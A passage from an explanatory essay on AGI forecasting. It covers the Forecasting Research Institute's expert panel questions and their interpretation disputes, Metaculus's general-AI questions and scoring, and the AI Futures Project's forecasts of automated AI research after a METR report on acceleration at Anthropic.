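The medians of the first two columns multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' overall chances is 30%. Much of the difference comes from Expert C, who thinks today's methods will either succeed fairly soon or not at all, and so gives a low chance and an early date. If everyone who thought AGI more likely also expected it sooner, multiplying the medians would give the right answer. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each panelist's numbers first and then taking the median.

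The years from 2039 to 2065 describe a typical expert's uncertainty, not how much the experts disagree. A panel whose members all gave identical answers could produce the same three dates. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts in the first three surveys, and each expert's uncertainty for the other 49%. If the AGI forecasts vary in a similar way, the full spread of opinion is considerably wider than those 26 years.

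### Forecasting a panel's verdict

Answers to the AGI question are forecasts of how the panelists will vote. The institute uses a vote because nobody is going to test a system against top professionals in every office occupation, and experts would argue about the results even if someone did. Anyone can check the outcome of a vote, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts.

The drawback is that the answer combines two beliefs, one about AI and one about the panel. The chance of a yes vote is

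P(yes vote) = P(event) × P(yes vote, if the event happens) + P(no event) × P(yes vote, if it doesn't).

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through a case. (LEAP is the panel's acronym, and titotal is the pseudonym of a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum.) Someone gives rapid AI progress a 23% chance. She thinks that the panel will recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, but will also announce it 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her chance of a "rapid" verdict should then be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, which is well above her 23% for the event itself.

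For AGI, the vote could come years after the event, since persuading a majority may take that long, especially if experts raise their standards as systems improve. It could also come before the event, if an impressive product persuades a majority before anyone has tried it on the harder occupations. Respondents also have to guess who will be voting. The experts are about 40 years old on average, so many will be near retirement by 2050 and few will be left to vote in the 2090s. The institute did not also ask for the probability of the event itself, so the size of the difference between the two forecasts is unknown.

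According to titotal, Ezra Karger, one of the panel's designers, has another argument for asking about verdicts. If a stubborn panelist will say that progress was rapid whatever happens, his own opinion is useless, but his forecast of what his colleagues will say may still be useful, and the institute can reward him for getting it right. titotal objects that one answer can't separate a panelist's beliefs about progress from his beliefs about how the panel will judge it. A panelist who gives a "rapid" verdict a 50% chance may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will judge it correctly, or he may think that the panel votes at random.

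Both arguments seem right, and they support asking about the event as well as the vote. Forecasts of the vote are useful for scoring people, but to find out what experts believe about AI, the institute also needs to ask them directly about the event.

### The dispute over "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress

An argument in November 2025 showed how easily people confuse these questions. In its first survey, the institute described three levels of AI capability for the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened. These are some of the details:

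| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as well as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

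The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. In its original paper, the institute reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected that the slow scenario was nearly AGI already, and noted that panelists could not choose anything less. Someone offered only large amounts of progress may take the smallest as a cautious guess and adjust their other answers upwards. Bouchard later pointed out that even Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

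Murphy replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still pick it. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the answers were evidence against a strong wording effect, because panelists would surely have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had thought it very ambitious. Bouchard answered that people could use almost any result to argue that the wording was harmless, and that the only way to find out is to give different people different versions of the question. Bouchard is right that this takes an experiment, and the gap between the answers for "tasks" and "occupations" in the AI Impacts surveys is a good reason to run one.

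The software part of the slow scenario looks less ambitious now than it did then. In May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% time horizon of just over three hours. Test tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, but AI completing half of the eight-hour jobs by 2030 no longer seems far-fetched, though the household robots may still be. Bouchard's more basic complaint still holds, because the 28% combines people who expect household robots with people who expect almost no progress, and the two groups can't be separated.

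The Forecasting Research Institute still asks for forecasts that assume slow or rapid AI progress. In its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for instance, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. Interpreting such a comparison requires knowing how much progress counts as "slow".

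The other objection was that the "23% chance" treated a forecast share of votes as a probability. As Bouchard put it, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning. One panelist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does. The institute scores this kind of answer by its squared error, so the second panelist's best answer is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is also 23%. But the first panelist is sure that most of the panel won't choose "rapid", while the second thinks there is a 23% chance that most will.

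titotal took up this objection with the institute, which changed the paper by early December 2025. The corrected text says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the mistake had little effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the paper did not depend on this question, but saw it as the closest thing in the survey to what most readers want to know.

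The correction doesn't show how panelists understood the question. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, and the institute's own staff described it in different ways. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. If many others also misread it and gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original "23% chance" may be closer to what they meant than the corrected version. The figure is too uncertain to use as a precise statement under either interpretation.

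The 2026 AGI question avoids this confusion because respondents give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, though they are still forecasting a vote.

### How opinions changed in nine months

The institute has already repeated one question from its first survey. Panelists answer it by giving the chance that AI will be at each level of a scale by the end of 2040. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society from 5 (a leading brand of windscreen wipers) to 10 (the rise of humans). Credit cards and social media are at level 7, electricity and cars at level 8, and agriculture and the industrial revolution at level 9.

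Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both in the summer of 2025 and in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated an expected level for each person by multiplying every level by its probability and adding up the results:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

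(The public are not among the 264.)

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The share of these experts who gave their highest probability to level 8 also rose, from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often gave their highest probability to level 7 in 2025 and to level 8 in 2026.

Because these are the same people, a change in who replied can't explain the rise. But not everyone's answer rose. While 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. Some of those who moved that far in nine months probably never had a firm opinion. The institute says it will never resolve this question because it is too subjective, so panelists could win prizes for their written explanations but not for accuracy.

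In 2026, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by the end of 2040. Level 9 is roughly the scale of change Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. Yet the AGI answers imply only a little over a 20% chance that most panelists will agree by 2040 that AGI exists. The comparison is rough because the 35% is an average, which a few very confident people can raise, while the other figure comes from medians. Still, some panelists seem to expect AI to rival the industrial revolution before it can beat the best professionals in every office job, or at least before most of the panel agrees that it can.

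## Metaculus questions on general AI

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, settles its two main questions on general AI with tests set out in writing, including ones involving a school exam, a video game and a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute will instead settle its AGI question by a vote of its panel. On 26 October 2026, the median dates on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes one of the company's most-cited questions as asking when AGI will arrive, but the tests are much narrower than that description suggests.

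### How Metaculus combines and rewards forecasts

Anyone can sign up and forecast, and nobody stakes money. About 1,800 people have answered the weak question and 1,900 the general one. Each uses sliders to draw a probability curve over future dates. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", which it describes as the median of the forecasts with extra weight on recent ones. Suppose three people said 2035 last year and two said 2029 this week. The ordinary median is 2035, but if the newer forecasts count double, the weighted median is 2029.

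Old forecasts can stay in the calculation for many years. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast if the user has not confirmed or changed it for 10% of the question's lifetime. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020 and closes in January 2200, so 10% of its lifetime is 18 years. Under this rule, a forecast from the opening day could count until 2038, although its weight shrinks as people add newer ones.

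Metaculus awards points for accuracy based on the logarithmic score, according to its *Scores FAQ*. For a yes-or-no question, the score is ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a date, it is ln(*f*(*t*)), where *f*(*t*) is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual date *t*. As with the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by giving the probabilities they actually believe. Metaculus rescales the result so that a forecast no better than chance gets 0 points and a perfect yes-or-no forecast gets 100.

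Metaculus then averages the score from the opening to the scheduled closing date. If the question resolves early, every remaining day counts as zero. Without the zeros, people could game a question such as whether a new astronaut will land on the Moon before 2030. Until the deadline, that question can only resolve as yes, so they could forecast nearly 100% at first and lower their forecast towards the end.

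But when a question stays open for 180 years, the zeros leave almost no points to win. If a system qualifies on 3 September 2027, someone who joined in late October 2026 and scored 100 every day until then would end up with about half a point. Someone who had done equally well since the question opened would get about four. Honest forecasting is still the best strategy, but the points give forecasters little incentive to do research. Metaculus says that its forecasters also want to be right, to learn and to have fun, and those motives probably matter more here.

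### The tests for weakly general AI

Metaculus first published the weak question under a grander name, as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It set four tests, all of which it considered easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the program from a human.
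- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande. It consists of sentences in which only common sense shows what a word like "it" refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of an SAT, the US college entrance exam, from about 2015–2020. The system must work from images of the pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
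- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all this. It should be able to explain its answer to an exam problem, for instance, or name the objects in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude four specialised programs combined into one.

The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, and no program ever won the silver prize. The question's wording allows other tests of the same type. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations when the researchers had told it to play a persona. It is a matter of judgement whether this result counts as reliably passing a prize-standard test.

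Language models trained specially for WinoGrande had passed 90% by 2022. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 without such training. Current models very probably do better, but developers have mostly stopped reporting results on a test this easy.

GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. But the question limits training data, and the data for a model trained on much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so an outsider can't confirm that a commercial model qualifies, whatever its score.

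*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because a player must do many things right before scoring any points. Programs such as Uber's Go-Explore have explored all the rooms, but only after thousands of hours of simulated play. No regular contest uses the 100-hour limit. On the betting site Manifold, a user who bet no on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* gave this game and the "unified" rule as the reasons. The Metaculus question was still open in late October 2026, so Metaculus had not yet accepted any system as meeting all four criteria.

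### The tests for the first general AI system

The other question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of its criteria. They again require one unified system, but only some humans need to be able to pass:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. One success is enough if Metaculus staff consider the test well designed.
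- Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90% on a set of multiple-choice exams published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS at the first attempt.

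Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by the end of 2024. They can almost certainly solve the programming problems too, though developers now prefer harder tests and seldom publish APPS scores.

Somebody would have to organise a demonstration to test the other two criteria. Two hours of hostile questions is a much harder test than five minutes of chat, and a company gains little from a chatbot that can convincingly deny being a machine. Assembling the model car requires a dexterous robot as well as a capable AI system. 80,000 Hours considers this criterion too strict, because robotics is behind other areas of AI and a system could do remote office work or help with research without meeting it.

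### Why the median is not a date for AGI

The weak question could stay open long after a system is able to pass if nobody tests a current model on an old video game under the required conditions. The original rules make resolution easier by accepting a credible statement from the developers in place of a public test, but the developers still have to be interested enough to make one.

Under the same rules, the question resolves to the first day on which the qualifying system and its capabilities were public knowledge, even if Metaculus only accepts the claim later. This may explain why the forecast of 26 October 2026 gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, over a month earlier. Some forecasters may have thought that a qualifying system was already public, though others may just not have updated their forecasts.

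The general question could also resolve too early. 80,000 Hours points out that a model could meet the question's criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs or automate research, since none of the tests requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas. Traders in Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* put the chance of a resolution without real AGI at 76%. But that market had seven traders, and its creator decides the outcome based on whether he or she feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

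The median of 8 November 2030 is therefore a forecast of when someone will show a system passing these particular tests. AGI could arrive several years before or after that date. Other Metaculus forecasts suggest that its users think of AGI as something much bigger. The 28 people who forecast the US employment-to-population ratio five years after AGI gave a median of 39.7%, compared with nearly 60% today, a drop that passing an exam and building a model car would not imply.

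Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median answer is 28.1 months. Adding this to the weak question's median gives January 2030, ten months before the general question's median. Adding medians is only a rough method, and just 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Still, forecasters may expect superintelligence to exist before a robot builds the Ferrari that the general question requires. Or, like many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys, they may not check their answers to different questions against each other.

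### How the medians have moved

In 2020, according to 80,000 Hours, the median for the general question was 50 years away. It fell steeply over the next few years, but since early 2025 both medians have moved back and forth:

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
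| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, a period of fast progress in AI, the weak median moved 16 months later. It would have moved later even if nobody had changed their mind, so the shift is not necessarily a sign of growing scepticism. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would qualify by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation between the first two dates puts about 36% of the probability before 26 July 2026. If no system had qualified by then, that 36% would be ruled out, and the new median would be the date that splits the remaining 64% in half. This is the 68% point on the old curve, which linear interpolation places in July 2029.

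The straight line probably gives a date some months too late, because the chance per year falls over that period. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a qualifying system already existed unnoticed. But the actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, earlier than the calculated date. Forecasters may even have become slightly more optimistic while their median date moved later.

The same calculation explains only about half of the general question's move from April 2030 to July 2032 during 2025, so forecasters on that question probably did become more doubtful. The group of forecasters also grew, from 1,499 people in the earlier forecast to 1,741 in August. Another possible cause is the change Metaculus announced in June 2025 to its rules on withdrawing old forecasts, but under the current default, no forecast on this question would expire before 2038.

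All of these explanations are conjecture, and the reasons forecasters give don't help much. Metaculus lets users propose and vote on "key factors" that could make the date earlier or later. In March 2026, a Chinese war with Taiwan had 84 votes on the general question and was labelled "earlier". That is hard to believe, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Strong US regulation and a collapse in AI funding were also labelled "earlier". Delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid, together with export controls on chips, would make the date earlier according to the general question's list, but later according to the list on Anthony's question in October 2025. AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna had 22 votes on that second list. The lists show that forecasters think about chips, power, money and regulation, but they don't explain any particular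 change in the median.

From July to October 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and the median for general AI moved about two years earlier. Either forecasters revised their opinions, or the people who updated their forecasts that autumn expected faster progress than those who had updated earlier. The passing of time can't explain the change, because it only pushes a median later.

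### Written tests and expert votes

Both Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute rely on a written definition and somebody's judgement. If people dispute a claim about the weak question, the original rules call for a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. But most of the Metaculus criteria involve a score or a demonstration that anyone can inspect, while the institute's panelists will probably have to vote without one.

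Written tests also keep the standard fixed, since the pass mark for an old SAT doesn't rise as AI improves. Metaculus is reluctant to change the meaning of an open question because this would be unfair to people who have already made forecasts. As a result, the questions still depend on what seemed a good sign of general intelligence in 2020.

A vote doesn't depend on tests that can become obsolete, since the institute can ask its panelists for a verdict whether or not anyone has built a model Ferrari. The panelists can also consider abilities that no benchmark covers. But nobody can independently repeat their judgement, and a different panel might reach another verdict.

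The two methods could disagree in either direction. If an AI system met the institute's definition, which leaves out physical work, before any robot could handle small screws, the panel should agree that AGI exists, but the Metaculus question would stay open. If a system passed the exams, fooled the judges and built the car, but lost track of any project that took more than a day, Metaculus would have to resolve its question, but the panel should say that AGI does not exist.

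A funder could fix part of the problem with the written tests by paying someone to run all eight on the leading systems every year. The questions would then no longer stay open because nobody had run the tests, although passing would still be weak evidence that a system can do most people's jobs.

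## Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to do AI research without people, a narrower milestone than AGI. In August 2026, the earliest median among its forecasters was the end of 2028. By November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

### Why forecast research instead of AGI

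The main reason is that if AI systems speed up AI research, their successors will arrive sooner and speed it up further. Forecasters who expect this feedback loop to be strong think most other milestones will follow the automation of AI research within a few years, or even months. Those who expect it to be weak think automating AI research will matter about as much as automating any other occupation.

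AI research also happens almost entirely on computers, so a system could take it over without the robot hands that Metaculus requires for its model Ferrari. And the goal is easier to define than AGI, a term that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely abandons in favour of a series of milestones:

- An automated coder can do all of an AI company's coding. The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
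- A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A company would choose it over a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this means it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US.
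- Artificial superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the best lawyer is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent one is at nine.

The first two milestones compare AI working alone with people working without AI. A company could reach either and still get more done by keeping its staff and giving them AI, so it might not lay anyone off.

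### From a trend to a date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, a forerunner of this one, used the human brain to estimate the computing power needed for transformative AI. Both models measure progress in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If a company trains a system with four times as much computing power, and better methods make each unit three times as productive, effective compute rises twelvefold.

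The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on METR's time horizons rather than on the brain. It uses the 80% horizon, which can be far shorter than the 50% one. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Forecasters have to guess what horizon an automated coder would need. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, initially guessed three years of work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much.

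If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

*d* × log₂(*H* / *h*),

where *d* is the doubling time, *H* the horizon required and *h* the horizon today. Take an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026, roughly METR's figure for the Mythos preview, and count a year of work as 2,000 hours:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | March 2028 | November 2028 |
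| 1 year | May 2029 | July 2030 |
| 3 years | November 2029 | April 2031 |
| 100 years | August 2031 | August 2033 |

Tripling the requirement from one year to three adds six to nine months, but a doubling time of 5.5 months instead of 4 adds more than a year. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the requirement and shortened his estimate of the doubling time, both of which make the forecast earlier. Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors, cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. The top and bottom rows show requirements of one month and 100 years because Kokotajlo has asked whether either could be the right one.

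These dates are later than most of the project's forecasts because the project's model doesn't assume a steady doubling rate. Its authors expect AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of any length, but a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. They therefore prefer a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling is easier than the last. In a simplified example, suppose the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches one year of work in about 35 months, instead of 52 at a steady rate, and becomes infinite in 5.5 / 0.1 = 55 months.

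In December 2025, Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential curve in the model and kept his other settings the same. This delayed his date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed a doubling time of about four months, the date became 2030. Recent data can't show which curve is right, because a superexponential trend looks much like a fast exponential one in its early years. Kokotajlo also attributed the faster growth since 2024 partly to a form of training that companies had scaled up quickly and could not keep scaling at the same pace.

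### Other anchors

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge", because it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two other ways of estimating the effective compute required.

The forecasters' favourite measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They extrapolate the uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, the extra will be 8 after two years, and engineers will work nine times as fast. They extend the trend until uplift reaches the level expected of an automated coder. Uplift is closer to what the forecasters want to know than the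 length of a test task is, but good measurements of it are scarce. Engineers' own estimates are a poor substitute, since METR found in an earlier study that people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them.

The other new anchor is revenue. The AI Futures Project had already tried a crude version of this method in 2025, when the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year and their revenue was growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admitted that this extrapolation was somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but still gave it some weight, reasoning that AI could in principle do everything.

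### Research inputs and feedback

An anchor sets how much effective compute a milestone needs in the model. The milestone's date then depends on how fast a company accumulates that compute, which depends on its chips, researchers and software progress. The model assumes that growth in computing power and staff will slow as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment.

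AI enters the calculation in two ways. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, and better research taste makes each experiment more useful. Both improve the software, which raises effective compute and so produces better AI. But experiments may have to wait for computing power, so making coders ten times as productive doesn't make research ten times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, which slows research further.

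Whether progress takes off after full automation depends on which of these effects is stronger. The model represents this with *b*, the time that one doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take 33 months when *b* is 0.7, about the value behind the AI 2027 scenario, and more than seven years when *b* is 1.2.

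The December 2025 model has a median *b* of 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste. In 38% of its simulations *b* is below 1, which makes progress self-reinforcing even without more chips. The full forecasts are faster than these figures suggest because they include growth in computing power. In some simulations, though, automating research doesn't lead to an explosion, and superintelligence arrives only once more computing power is available.

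### Where judgement enters

Only some of the model's settings come from data, and the forecasters call the rest intuitive guesses. They run many simulations with different settings to get a distribution of dates. Each forecaster uses his own settings and then adjusts the result by hand.

Lifland's model run in December 2025 gave a median of late 2030. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the previous model's forecast, from December 2028 to 2030, and felt that it had served him well. Kokotajlo felt intuitively that the automated coder could not be more than five years away. He mostly deferred to the model, keeping its median but widening the range, which left a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

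The published medians are therefore personal forecasts informed by a model. This is reasonable, since a model's output doesn't account for errors in the model itself, but it means the results depend more on judgment than a graph of them suggests.

### How the medians have moved

| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
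| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

(The April 2026 post gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032.)

The milestone changes twice in this table. The superhuman coder of April 2025 was harder to achieve than the automated coder that replaced it. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as a system that does the work of the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run lots of copies. In the accompanying model, this meant 30 times the speed and 30 copies of each coder. The move to later dates in December 2025 was larger than it looks, because the new dates are for an easier milestone.

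Little of that move came from new evidence about AI. With Lifland's settings, the central date for the superhuman coder went from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The old model had a bug and an unnoticed assumption that software research never gets harder. Slower growth in computing power and staff added a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments use added another. The remaining year came from updated settings, including slightly over half a year for slower progress in the 80% horizon.

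In April 2026, by contrast, the forecast dates moved earlier mainly because of new data. METR had revised its test suite, new models had continued the fast trend, and coding agents were selling extremely well. The AI Futures Project reported that its medians for top-expert-dominating AI had also moved earlier, by about a year and a half. The August update changed the dates only slightly.

### The METR report of November 2026

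The forecasters changed their minds in November because of an investigation inside a single company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

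METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

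METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which began in late 2025. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, mostly used as an assistant to human researchers. Other factors had probably mattered more at the start.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude from the report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This is a far bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because staff are only one input to research. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

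An observation that a model considered so unlikely is a reason to doubt the model, the observation or both. The authors mostly doubted the model, and tried several ways of forecasting the superhuman AI researcher afresh:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
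| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend growth in the research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the old model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the methods rely on information from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date comes from simulations that the authors had considered very unlikely, and it gets later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

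The authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the authors urgently want one. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

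### How far the report supports the new dates

The 1.7 is only as good as the 1.9 and the 80%, and both are shaky. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. If AI is responsible for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4 times, its own contribution is only about 1.3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A result of 1.3 would have surprised him very little. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

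The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional. But METR could also be underestimating future progress, since automating more of the research may speed it up further. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and has no confidence in this conclusion.

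Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including evidence on the role of training compute. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. The acceleration is also much harder to see in Anthropic's public models alone. The estimate Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7 times, and it rose to 1.9 when METR added newer, unreleased models.

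Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. This is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it doesn't make the number more credible to outsiders.

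METR's independence makes up for some of this. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also criticised its host, Anthropic. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 2026 models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

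The report is good evidence that research at Anthropic had sped up and that AI was partly responsible. It is weaker evidence for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would also require the acceleration to continue and research taste to improve along with test scores. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz largely welcomes the new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

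### How the press reported the dates

Journalists have confused both the milestones and the types of date. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is a story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. On the news site Digit, Quinn reported that superintelligence "might be just two years away" according to a new model. But 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year, the one he considered most likely, and his median was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

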